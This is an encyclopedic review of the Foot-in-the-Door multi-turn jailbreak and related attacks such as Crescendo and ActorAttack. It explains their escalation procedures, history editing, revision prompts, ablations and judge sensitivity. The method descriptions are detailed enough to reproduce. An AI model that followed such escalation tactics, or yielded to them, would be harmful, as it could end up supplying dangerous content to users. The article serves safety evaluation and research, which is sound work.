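# The Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) jailbreak: gradual escalation against language models

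## What is a foot-in-the-door jailbreak, and where does the idea come from?

The Foot-in-the-Door attack, or FITD, is an automated method for getting a chatbot to answer a question that its developer trained it to refuse. It starts with a harmless question on a related subject and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps within one conversation. Zixuan Weng of the University of Notre Dame and Xiaolong Jin of Purdue University developed it with Jinyuan Jia and Xiangyu Zhang. They released a preprint in February 2025 and presented the peer-reviewed version that November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin et al., 2025) reports an average success rate of 94% on one standard test set, across seven models from 2023 and 2024. The name comes from door-to-door selling, by way of a well-known experiment in social psychology.

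### Terms and test sets

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to continue text. Developers then train it further to shape how it answers people. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for things like malware or threats. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse.

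Many jailbreaks are single-turn, with the whole attack in one message. The attacker might hide the request in a role-play or write it in a cipher. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attack over several messages. This is possible because a model reads the conversation history, meaning the earlier messages and answers, before it writes each reply. After exchanging ten messages with a chatbot, an attacker has influenced most of what the chatbot reads next, including its own earlier answers.

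In FITD, the model under attack is called the target model. A second model, the assistant model, writes the attacker's messages and checks the target's answers. After the conversation, a third model, the judge, decides whether the attack succeeded. Weng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and had it assess both how harmful the answer was and how well it matched the original request, since a harmful answer to a different question doesn't count as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. The ASR depends on the judge as well as the target, because a judge that accepts vague answers will produce a higher rate from the same conversations.

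The requests come from two public collections that researchers use to test on the same questions. JailbreakBench holds 100 harmful requests. Weng and colleagues took the validation set of 80 requests from HarmBench, a larger collection. One extra success raises the success rate by 1 percentage point on JailbreakBench and by 1.25 points on the HarmBench set, so gaps of two or three points between attacks mean little.

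### The effect in people

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, psychologists at Stanford University, described the foot-in-the-door effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about household products. Three days later they called again and asked to send five or six men into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list their contents. Women who had taken the first call agreed more than twice as often as women who heard only the large request. In another experiment, they asked residents to put up a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front yard. Of the residents first asked to display a small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of those who received only the large request.

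The usual explanation is psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they are like partly by observing what they do. Someone who has put up a small road-safety sign may conclude that they are the kind of person who supports road safety, and so agree to put up a bigger one. A related explanation, which doesn't involve self-image, is that people dislike being inconsistent. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that several processes operate at once, including self-perception, commitment, conformity and reactance (the urge to resist pressure, which presumably works against the effect).

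Self-perception theory has a mixed record. It predicts that a more demanding first request should work better, because people learn more about themselves from agreeing to it. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) pooled the experiments then available, did not find that relationship, and judged the theory seriously flawed. Burger's later review did find larger first requests more effective. Dariusz Dolinski, a psychologist in Wrocław, objected that people grant some requests and reject others on an ordinary day, so it is hard to see why one small favour for a researcher should still affect how they see themselves days later.

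The effect is much smaller than the road-sign experiment suggests. Dillard and colleagues put the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If about half of all people agree to the large request, that is a gap of roughly 17 percentage points between people who received the small request first and people who didn't, compared with 59 in the sign experiment. The most recent synthesis, in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), covers only experiments with requests to help or give. Across 37 results, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with about 0.35 for Dillard and colleagues' 1984 figure on the same scale. One of the synthesis's three checks for missing unpublished studies pointed to possible bias, so Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues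 acknowledge that 0.44 may be too high.

Direct replications have been less successful. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports attempts to repeat the procedure from *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966) in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. According to the paper, nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original.

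A further problem with applying this research to jailbreaks is what the requests are for. Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only with a prosocial topic. A typical experiment asks people to help promote a blood drive and then to give blood. Weng and colleagues instead rely on the idea that a person who has justified one small unethical act becomes readier to commit worse ones. Ferguson and colleagues tested for that pattern in a second meta-analysis, with 132 results from 14,443 participants, and found no reliable sign of it under any condition. Where an initial bad act did reliably change later behaviour, people made up for it by behaving better. The human research is therefore best treated as the source of the idea for FITD. It gives little reason to expect the attack to work, so the evidence for that has to come from tests with models.

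### Does anything like it occur in language models?

The largest tests come from a group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, working with Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose book *Influence* made seven "principles of persuasion" famous. One of these, commitment, is the foot-in-the-door technique of getting a small agreement first and then asking for more. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried to make GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, insult the user or explain how to synthesise a restricted drug. They ran 1,000 conversations for every combination of request, principle and condition, 28,000 in all.

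Commitment had the strongest effect. When asked directly, the model delivered the insult in 18.8% of conversations, but it did so in all of them after first producing a milder insult. For the drug question, the rate rose from 0.7% to 100%. Averaged over both requests, commitment raised compliance from about 10% to 100%, while the seven principles taken together raised it from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, commitment was still the most reliable of the seven.

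Meincke and colleagues note that their effects were about ten times the usual size in social science experiments. They also warn against ranking the principles, because each result depends on how they worded the prompts. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the principles raised compliance in only half of the conversations. The group now labels *Call Me A Jerk* a preliminary study on its web page.

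The follow-up study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The researchers ran 126,000 conversations with three newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers dropped the insult requests and tried in every conversation to get synthesis instructions for one of six regulated substances. They chose these from substances that the models sometimes discussed and sometimes refused to discuss. In the commitment condition, the model first answered a question about an easier, related compound.

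Commitment raised compliance from 47% to 83%. The gain fell from about 90 percentage points to 36, partly because a rate that starts at 47% can rise by only 53 points. The small first request still produced about two thirds of the possible increase. All seven principles together raised compliance much less, from 35.3% to 51.3%. The researchers attribute the overall decline to harder requests and more resistant models, which sometimes identified the persuasion attempt in their written reasoning. These differences make the comparison across years rough, but the foot-in-the-door effect still appeared in a newer generation of models, from three developers, and with a more serious kind of request.

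It does not follow that any friendly opening softens a model up. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine current models on requests for a negative verdict about a class of real institutions, such as naming the one that deserves some allegation. In one condition the model first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. That harmless exchange lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The nine include the three from the Wharton study, and the drop on those was steep:

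| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% |

On GPT-5 mini, by contrast, the Wharton commitment treatment doubled the share of requests that the model did not refuse, from 32.7% to 65.8%. The difference is most likely due to what the first question asked for. In the Wharton conversations, the first request was a smaller version of the second, and both asked for a synthesis. Jordan's first question asked for a fact and the second asked for an accusation, so answering the first set no precedent for the second. Jordan used a single family of fairly mild requests and only one preliminary question, so the test differed considerably from a jailbreak that escalates over many turns. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that one agreement makes the next more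 likely whatever the first was about.

Jordan's main experiment tested the reverse technique, door-in-the-face, in which the requester asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. In people this raises compliance a little. Among the models tested, it raised compliance on Claude Opus 5 from 29.3% to 65.8% but cut it on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.7% to 1.7%. If models had absorbed human compliance psychology from human text, one would expect the technique to raise compliance in both. Jordan suggests instead that a model tends to stay consistent with the refusal it has just given, so it can grant a smaller request that falls outside what it refused but turns down one that falls inside.

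Jordan offers this explanation for refusals only. If models also tended to stay consistent with requests they had granted, that would account for the commitment results without any self-image. The first phone call in Freedman and Fraser's experiment still affected people three days later, whereas in the Wharton experiment the text of the first exchange was still part of the model's input. Jordan describes the Wharton treatment as relying on "scripted prior compliance". If that is right, a written record of agreement was enough. Meincke and colleagues say they do not know why persuasion works on models. Their best guess is that human writing is full of people following through on commitments, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. Both accounts fit the commitment results, and neither team examined a model's internal workings to determine which is correct. The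 behaviour resembles the human effect but is several times stronger, and its cause is unknown.

### An earlier attack with the same name

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), at China's National University of Defense Technology, turned the psychology into an automated jailbreak before Weng and colleagues did. Their paper, *Foot In The Door*, also calls the method FITD, and it is more committed to the psychology. In their view, a harmful question puts a model in a state like cognitive dissonance, because helping the user conflicts with obeying its safety rules, and a jailbreak works by resolving that conflict in favor of helping. They offer this as an interpretation of known jailbreaks and do not test it separately from the attack.

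Wang and colleagues start with the forbidden question. Their program splits it into milder sub-requests only if the target refuses, and splits again if those fail. Weng and colleagues prepare the whole escalation sequence before the conversation starts and adjust it when the target resists. Wang and colleagues' earlier attack succeeded on average for 83.9% of 60 harmful questions across eight models, ranging from 65.0% on GPT-4 to 98.3% on ChatGLM-2. GPT-4 judged the answers, and those with added warnings still counted as successes.

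To explain what is new in their work, Weng and colleagues compare it with two other multi-turn jailbreaks, Crescendo and ActorAttack, which they argue depend on fixed, handwritten seed prompts and succeed less often. They also claim as new their analysis of what they call self-corruption, a model's drift towards harmful answers under the influence of its earlier ones. Neither point clearly separates their attack from that of Wang and colleagues, who had already automated a gradual approach and explained it by the model's consistency with its previous answers. Weng and colleagues did not test Wang's method as a baseline, and the two average success rates, 83.9% and 94%, come from different models, questions and judges, so they cannot show which attack is stronger.

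## How does the attack work, and does gradual escalation explain its success?

### The procedure

FITD has two stages. In the first, before the conversation begins, the assistant model (by default OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) prepares the escalation sequence. It writes a harmless request on a related subject and drafts three candidates for each later step. It then selects a series that escalates gradually and ends by stating the harmful aim openly. In the main tests, the sequence had 12 steps.

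The program then sends the requests to the target model one at a time, and the assistant model checks each reply for a refusal. If the target answered, the request and the answer stay in the conversation history and the next request follows. If the target refused, the program deletes the refused request and goes back to the last answer it did get. What it does next depends on whether that answer gave what its own request had asked for:

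- If the answer was evasive or incomplete, the program points this out and asks the target to revise it. Weng and colleagues call this step Re-Align.
- If the answer was adequate, the assistant model writes an intermediate request, stronger than the last accepted one but milder than the refused one. This step is SlipperySlopeParaphrase. If the target refuses the intermediate request too, the assistant model rewords it until the target answers.

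Suppose the target answers requests 1 to 6 and refuses request 7. The program deletes request 7, so the history ends with answer 6. If answer 6 fell short of request 6, the program asks the target to revise it. Otherwise, the assistant model inserts a request between 6 and 7. In the published pseudocode, the program then moves to request 8 without resending request 7. An attack takes 16 model calls on average, and according to the preprint, Weng and colleagues made three attempts at each forbidden request.

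FITD combines foot-in-the-door escalation with an edited history and a demand for revision, so its overall success rate can't show which of them is responsible. The program deletes refused requests, which leaves a conversation in which the target has agreed to everything. This could matter a good deal, since a refusal left in the history made some of Jordan's models much less likely to grant the next request. The demand for revision, Re-Align, asks for a fuller answer to a request the target has already accepted, which is not escalation.

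### Taking the attack apart

Weng and colleagues removed parts of the attack one after another and reran it on JailbreakBench. The table gives the attack success rates for four of the target models.

| Target model | Full attack | Without Re-Align | Also without the alignment prompt | Also without SlipperySlopeParaphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 98% | 79% | 63% | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 92% | 92% | 91% | 75% |
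| Qwen-2-7B | 95% | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 94% | 83% | 81% | 80% |

The alignment prompt is the message that asks the target to revise its answer. In the pseudocode, Re-Align consists of sending this prompt and recording the reply, so it is unclear how the attack can remove Re-Align but keep the prompt.

The last column comes closest to testing escalation by itself, because it uses a prepared sequence and no repairs. The attack still succeeded for 59% to 80% of the requests, so most of the successes on these models did not depend on the repairs. But Weng and colleagues did not report how often the same models answered the forbidden request when asked directly. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many of the successes depended on escalation.

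The repairs had inconsistent effects. On LLaMA-3-8B, the two alignment parts accounted for 35 of the 39 points lost. On the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B, they accounted for one point, and SlipperySlopeParaphrase accounted for 16. On the Qwen models, removing Re-Align lowered the success rate by 20 and 11 points, and the other removals made almost no difference. Weng and colleagues describe Qwen-2 as holding steady at 75% without Re-Align, but the full attack had reached 95%. They conclude that all three parts are essential for a high success rate, but their figures support this for LLaMA-3-8B at most.

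All of these results rest on a single judge, and FITD's success rate is unusually sensitive to the choice of judge. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran five multi-turn attacks under the same conditions. Against GPT-4o, FITD succeeded on 86.8% of requests according to a judge adapted from FITD's own, but on only 17.6% when three judges had to agree. With so many borderline answers, part of Re-Align's apparent contribution may come from making vague answers specific enough for the judge to pass. That would still help an attacker, but it is different from wearing down the target's resistance. Zhang and colleagues also swapped components between the attacks, starting from Crescendo. The method for writing messages affected success most, while the rules for repairing and retrying had moderate effects.

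The success rate rose with the number of steps, then levelled off between 9 and 12. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2 peaked at 9 steps, and LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini at 12. At 15 steps the rate fluctuated and sometimes fell slightly. Much of the effect doesn't require a long escalation, since sequences of three or four steps did about as well as ReNeLLM, the strongest single-message attack in the comparison, which averaged 75% on JailbreakBench.

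The late steps also mattered more than the early ones. Weng and colleagues shortened 12-step conversations by keeping only some of the steps. Keeping the last few, such as steps 9 to 12, worked better than keeping the first few and jumping to the final request, such as steps 1, 2, 3 and 12. They attribute this to the size of the jump, which leaves the early requests unconnected to the last one. The result fits the persuasion experiments, where an earlier request helped if it was a smaller version of the later one. But the late steps are both more harmful than the early ones and closer to the final request, and the test does not separate these two factors. It also does not show that the attack could work without the early steps, because in the original conversation the target answered the late requests only after answering the early ones.

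### Is the model corrupting itself?

Weng and colleagues explain the attack by self-corruption, a drift they attribute to the target's own earlier answers. Their first piece of evidence is that the answers became more harmful. GPT-4o scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average across the target models rose from 2.32 at the first step to 4.23 at the twelfth. However, the requests also became more harmful, and GPT-4o scored each answer against the request at that step, so a model that simply answered every request would produce a similar rise. The starting average is also surprisingly high, since a completely safe answer scores 1 and the first request is supposed to be harmless.

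The second piece of evidence comes from the internal representations of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the lists of numbers into which the model converts words as it processes them. Weng and colleagues ran six-step attacks on the model for 100 JailbreakBench requests. They averaged the representations of a set of safe words and a set of harmful words to define a "safe" and a "harmful" direction, then used these directions to sort the words of every request into safe, harmful and neutral groups. The cosine similarity between the safe and harmful groups, which is 0 for unrelated representations and 1 for representations that point the same way, rose from 0.15 at the first step to 0.62 at the sixth. They interpret this as the model losing the distinction between safe and harmful.

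They also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each word of its input when it computes the next stage. In the last three layers of the model, attention to harmful words fell from 0.30 to almost zero, with most of the drop between steps 1 and 2. Attention to safe words never exceeded 0.02. For the model's answers, they calculated an alignment score at each step:

alignment score = (refusal + safety boundary + dissimilarity) / 3

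Refusal is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The safety boundary reflects, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the model favours safe next words over harmful ones. Dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the current answer and the final, harmful answer. The alignment score declined over the six steps, and the safety boundary fell mainly between steps 3 and 4, from 0.55 to 0.43. Because the changes in the input came first, Weng and colleagues conclude that corrupted representations lead to unsafe behaviour a few steps later.

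Several of these trends would appear without any corruption. Dissimilarity compares each answer with the final answer, so it must reach zero at the last step, which pulls the overall score down. The words in the safe and harmful groups change with every request, so the rise in similarity may reflect the wording of the later requests. Attention is a fixed total shared among all the words of the input. If the input included the conversation so far, as it does in the attack, each word's share would tend to shrink as the history grew. The history grows proportionally most between steps 1 and 2, when the first full answer is added. The program also raises the harmfulness of the requests on a schedule, so one measure can fall after another without being caused by it.

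Weng and colleagues report no control conversations, such as six steps on a harmless subject or the same final request after unrelated talk. Such controls could settle much of this question. They describe their analysis of self-corruption as preliminary, and it covers only one small model.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether self-corruption requires a model to have written the earlier answers itself. They took complete attack histories from LLaMA-3.1-8B and gave them to other models as if those models had taken part. The transferred histories succeeded for 76% of requests on Mistral-7B, 74% on Qwen-2 and 70% on GPT-4o mini, compared with 95% or 96% when FITD attacked each model separately. Most of the effect survived, and the shortfall is unsurprising because nobody had adapted the histories to the new models.

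*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) reports a similar result for Crescendo, using a better-controlled method. The Microsoft team, which includes two of Crescendo's creators, kept the final harmful answer identical and varied the conversation before it, so any change in the answer's representation had to come from that conversation. They analyzed the representations with classifiers trained on thousands of harmless and harmful answers to single requests. The classifiers sorted new examples with over 99% accuracy.

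LLaMA-3-8B's representation of the harmful answer lay near the harmful examples when the answer followed a direct request, but nearer the harmless ones when the same answer followed the Crescendo conversation. A single earlier exchange usually produced most of this shift. The researchers then put the entire conversation, including the model's answers, into one user message. The results were almost identical and the jailbreak generally still worked, so it made little difference whether the model appeared to have written the earlier answers. *M2S*, by Ha, Kim and colleagues, also found that multi-turn jailbreaks kept their effect when condensed into single messages.

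Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single Crescendo message looks harmful, so the model keeps treating the exchange as harmless through the last answer. On this account, the model's safety training stays intact during the conversation, but the model doesn't recognize the answer as one it should refuse. This explanation accounts for the transferred histories better than self-corruption does, but it rests on a close study of only five conversations, all successful attacks on LLaMA-3-8B and a hardened version of it. It may also fit FITD less well than Crescendo, because the attacker's aim is explicit in FITD's last request.

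### Does escalation beat other conversations?

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) tested how much the conversation history contributes by sending the same last message with and without it. They used GPT-5 to produce 1,500 conversations of five user messages each, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content, and tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They describe the conversations as foot-in-the-door attacks, but the messages are fixed in advance and not adjusted after a refusal. The table shows how often each model complied with the last message.

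| Target model | Illegal activities: last message alone | Illegal activities: with history | Offensive content: last message alone | Offensive content: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
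| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For illegal activities, the conversation history made a large difference to four of the five OpenAI models. With 1,000 conversations per condition, those gaps are too large to be due to chance. The gap for the fifth model, GPT-5 nano, was smaller and within the margin of error. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nearly everything with or without the history. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreed with human raters on 98% of a sample, but it was set to count even a slight hint of practical help as a success, so the rates are best used to compare the two conditions.

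The results for offensive content are harder to interpret. Including the conversation history lowered compliance on GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini and raised it on the other OpenAI models. These conversations barely escalate before the last message, and the OpenAI models complied with most of the last messages even without the history. The judge was also instructed to treat an answer's format alone as a sign of compliance, which Kumarappan and Mujoo acknowledge could inflate the rates.

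Even the clear results don't show whether escalation itself explains the attack's success. In both conditions, the last message includes an innocent-sounding reason for asking, so the experiment measures what the earlier messages add to an already disguised request. It also compares the escalating history only with no history. Four messages of small talk might have worked just as well, or might have backfired, as the harmless question did in Jordan's tests. Tests of escalation need controls like Jordan's, which compared the door-in-the-face sequence with a direct request, a request after a harmless exchange, and a request after an unrelated refusal.

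*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn jailbreaks, examined whether these attacks succeed because the conversation is long and offers many attempts, or because the attacker organises the requests towards a goal. The review compared FITD, run from its released code with a limit of ten turns, with a single direct request and with up to ten reworded repetitions of that request.

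| Target model | Direct request | Repeated requests | FITD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added 2 to 6 points to the direct request, while FITD added 39 to 62, so the number of attempts explains little of FITD's success. Zhang and colleagues also found that limiting FITD to ten interactions with no fresh starts lowered its success by at most 7.5 points on any of four models. The first column also gives the baseline missing from FITD's own evaluation. Llama-3 answered about a third of the forbidden requests without any attack, at least in GPT-4o's judgment, so the attack can't account for all of FITD's 96%.

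Repeated asking is a poor substitute for a neutral conversation because it builds up a history of refusals, which FITD deletes. The FITD condition also included Re-Align and SlipperySlopeParaphrase. The experiment therefore shows that the full attack beats repeated asking, but not that escalation by itself does.

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of request order in a second experiment, using a different attack, MRCJ. In this attack, the attacker asks a series of preliminary questions, each labelled with a level of malice, before the forbidden one. The researchers kept the number of questions constant and arranged them in order of increasing malice, arranged them randomly, or repeated only mild questions. They tested 50 forbidden requests on each of the seven target models.

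On Llama-3, rising order succeeded for 82% of requests, compared with 48% for random order and 46% for mild questions. On Gemma-2-9B, rising order beat mild questions by 72% to 48%, but it led random order by 6 points, or three requests. On the two Vicuna models, which are older open models with weaker safeguards, mild questions and rising order succeeded at the same rates, 96% and 100%, while random order fell below 30%. On Qwen-2 the differences were at most three requests, and on Mistral random order tied with rising order at 100%.

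Li and colleagues cautiously conclude that their results are "consistent with a contribution from intent organization" beyond the amount of context. Rising order never did worse than either alternative, which supports this conclusion. But it beat both by a wide margin on only one of the seven models, Llama-3, and nobody has run the same test on FITD's own sequences.

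## How often does it succeed, and how does it compare with Crescendo?

### The original results

Weng and colleagues found that FITD beat every other attack they tested, on all seven target models and both sets of requests. The table compares it with ActorAttack, the next strongest multi-turn attack, and with ReNeLLM, a single-message attack that came second overall. Each cell gives the ASR on JailbreakBench, then on HarmBench.

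| Target model | FITD | ActorAttack | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 92% / 94% | 63% / 53% | 69% / 61% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 98% / 93% | 59% / 50% | 62% / 50% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 95% / 93% | 59% / 58% | 73% / 70% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 94% / 88% | 52% / 54% | 74% / 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% / 94% | 70% / 69% | 91% / 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% / 93% | 58% / 50% | 80% / 55% |
| GPT-4o | 88% / 84% | 52% / 53% | 74% / 53% |
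| Average | 94% / 91% | 59% / 55% | 75% / 61% |

The paper reports 88% and 84% for GPT-4o in its results table, but 93% and 90% in the text. Its averages are consistent only with the table's figures, so those are probably correct.

FITD needed 16 model calls per attack on average, against 15 for ActorAttack and 10 for ReNeLLM. The FITD figure probably counts only messages to the target model. The assistant model would need about 33 calls just to draft three candidates for each later step, so a full attack would take more than 16 calls in total.

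The three attempts per request, which only the preprint mentions, could matter more. Weng and colleagues ran the other attacks with their default settings, and it is unclear how they combined three attempts into one success rate. If they counted a request as a success when any of the three attempts worked, the rate for one attempt could be much lower than 94%. For example, an attack that works 60% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent tries about 94% of the time. The inflation would be smaller in practice, because some requests are harder than others and so attempts at the same request aren't independent.

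In the transfer tests, attack histories from GPT-4o mini had a success rate of 85% on Mistral-7B, compared with 76% for those from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Weng and colleagues suggest that attacking a better-protected model produces strategies that also work on other models. This is little more than a guess, because the tests used only two source models. The preprint also reports that histories from GPT-4o mini succeeded for only 64% of requests on Qwen-1.5-7B, a less favourable result that the published text leaves out.

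Five of the seven targets are small open models, so the 94% average mostly describes small models from 2023 and 2024.

### How Crescendo works

Weng and colleagues did not run Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind. Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan released it in April 2024, ten months before the FITD preprint. Their paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, compares Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique.

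When people carried out Crescendo by hand, with at most four attempts per task, it succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task. That count includes two in which a filter then caught the answer. The automated version uses GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages. It opens with a general question about the subject, then builds each new message on the target's last answer, for up to ten rounds. A judge scores each answer, and GPT-4 uses the score to help choose what to ask next. If the target refuses, the program deletes the question from the conversation history and tries another wording, up to ten times.

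FITD and Crescendo both escalate gradually and delete refusals. FITD follows an escalation sequence prepared in advance and ends with a request that states the harmful aim. In Crescendo, the attacker writes the requests during the conversation, and the last one may not mention the aim because it can refer back to something the target has written.

Russinovich and colleagues tested how much this last difference matters on a mild task, getting Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. After two questions about the history of swearing, a final request that referred to the word only as "it" had an estimated 99.9% chance of success, compared with less than 1% when the request named the word. They based these estimates on how likely the model was to begin its answer with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual start of a refusal. This is a single example on one older model, but it suggests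 that FITD loses a considerable advantage by making its last request explicit.

Crescendo's main automated test used 50 requests from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests, with ten independent runs for each. On GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of runs succeeded, and at least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of the requests. On Gemini Pro, the two figures were 82.6% and 100%. FITD's 94% is therefore much higher than Crescendo's average on GPT-4 but slightly lower than the share of requests that succeeded at least once. The models and requests also differ, so neither comparison means much.

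In the preprint, Weng and colleagues say they left out Crescendo because its code was not public. They used ActorAttack instead because the ActorAttack paper had reported better results than Crescendo's. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes ActorAttack as building a network of fictional actors connected with the harmful aim and drawing the material out indirectly through them. The harmful content appears only late in the conversation.

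The code for the automated Crescendo attack did become available in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, as Russinovich and Salem (2025) announced in their July article, *Crescendo*. Weng and colleagues presented FITD at EMNLP a little over three months later, but the published paper still has no direct comparison with Crescendo.

### The two attacks under the same conditions

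Zhang and colleagues supplied one in 2026. They ran FITD, Crescendo and three other multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with the same model, Qwen-2.5-32B, writing the attacker's messages. GPT-4o judged the answers under three different sets of instructions:

- a yes/no judge adapted from FITD's own;
- a yes/no judge adapted from Chain of Attack, another multi-turn jailbreak;
- a judge that scores harmfulness from 1 to 5, adapted from X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating models to plan an attack, and from ActorBreaker, the later name for ActorAttack.

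Each attack had its own judge, and Crescendo's was the five-point judge. The researchers first allowed every attack up to 50 exchanges with the target, then repeated the test with a limit of ten exchanges and no fresh starts. The table shows each attack's success rate according to its own judge, then its rate when all three judges had to agree.

| Target model | FITD, own judge | FITD, three judges | FITD, three judges and ten exchanges | Crescendo, own judge | Crescendo, three judges | Crescendo, three judges and ten exchanges |
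|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 74.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 23.3% | 28.9% | 72.3% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.1% | 25.2% | 22.6% | 61.0% | 52.8% | 45.9% |

FITD has a higher success rate than Crescendo on every model when each attack uses its own judge, but a lower one on every model when all three judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Under that stricter standard and the ten-exchange limit, Crescendo's success rate is two to four times FITD's. On GPT-5, Crescendo succeeds on about 29 requests and FITD on about 12.

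The figures are noisy. FITD's three-judge rate on Llama-3-70B was nine requests higher with the tighter limit than with the generous one, though fewer exchanges shouldn't help an attack. Differences of five or six points are therefore best ignored, but chance can't account for the gaps between Crescendo and FITD under the ten-exchange limit, which range from 11 to 50 points.

The size of the budget doesn't explain the reversal either. When scored by their own judges, both attacks did nearly as well with ten exchanges as with 50. The ten-exchange limit mattered much more for ActorBreaker, which lost 20 to 36 points, and X-Teaming, which lost 16 to 31, because those two rely on starting again with a new approach when one fails.

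The results also undermine the original comparison with ActorAttack. FITD led ActorAttack by an average of 35 points on JailbreakBench, but it had no such lead here when all three judges had to agree. With the generous budget, ActorBreaker beat FITD on all four models, by 43.4% to 17.6% on GPT-4o. With ten exchanges, each was ahead on two models. Crescendo beat ActorBreaker on all four models with ten exchanges and on three with the generous budget, so Weng and colleagues were probably wrong to treat ActorAttack as a stronger stand-in for Crescendo.

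Zhang and colleagues note that the two strongest attacks in their strict comparison, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write their messages during the conversation, whereas FITD, ActorBreaker and Chain of Attack plan theirs beforehand. They suggest that the two do better because they react to the target's answers. This may not be a general rule, because Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained a model to write all its messages before seeing any answers, and it outperformed the template-based multi-turn attacks in their comparison. It succeeded on a single try for 80.1% of AdvBench requests, averaged over three targets.

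Feng and colleagues also argue that reacting to the target can cause what they call intent drift. If the target gives a mild, evasive answer and the attacker builds on it, the conversation can shift to a harmless subject. A prepared sequence avoids this problem. FITD's weaker results may therefore come more from the particular requests it prepares than from preparing them in advance.

### Why the judges disagree

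All three judges receive only the original forbidden request and one answer from the target. This keeps the innocent-looking messages that led up to the answer from influencing the verdict, but it also means that a judge can miss harmful information that the target spread over several answers. That limitation applies to every attack in the comparison, so the large differences must come mainly from how the judges treat partial answers.

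FITD's judge labels each answer "safe" or "unsafe", even when the answer provides only some of what the attacker wanted. Its instructions count an answer as unsafe if it contains harmful content that addresses the request in specific detail, even if the target added a warning. The five-point scale has intermediate scores, such as 4 for an answer that contains prohibited material but doesn't directly fulfil the request. Zhang and colleagues found that the five-point judge gave consistently lower success rates than the two yes/no judges.

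General leniency is only part of the explanation, however. The Chain of Attack judge also gives yes/no verdicts, and its success rates were generally similar to those from FITD's judge, but on FITD itself its rate was less than half as high. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack can become too closely fitted to it. In FITD's case, Re-Align may contribute, since it prompts the target for the kind of specific detail that FITD's judge checks for.

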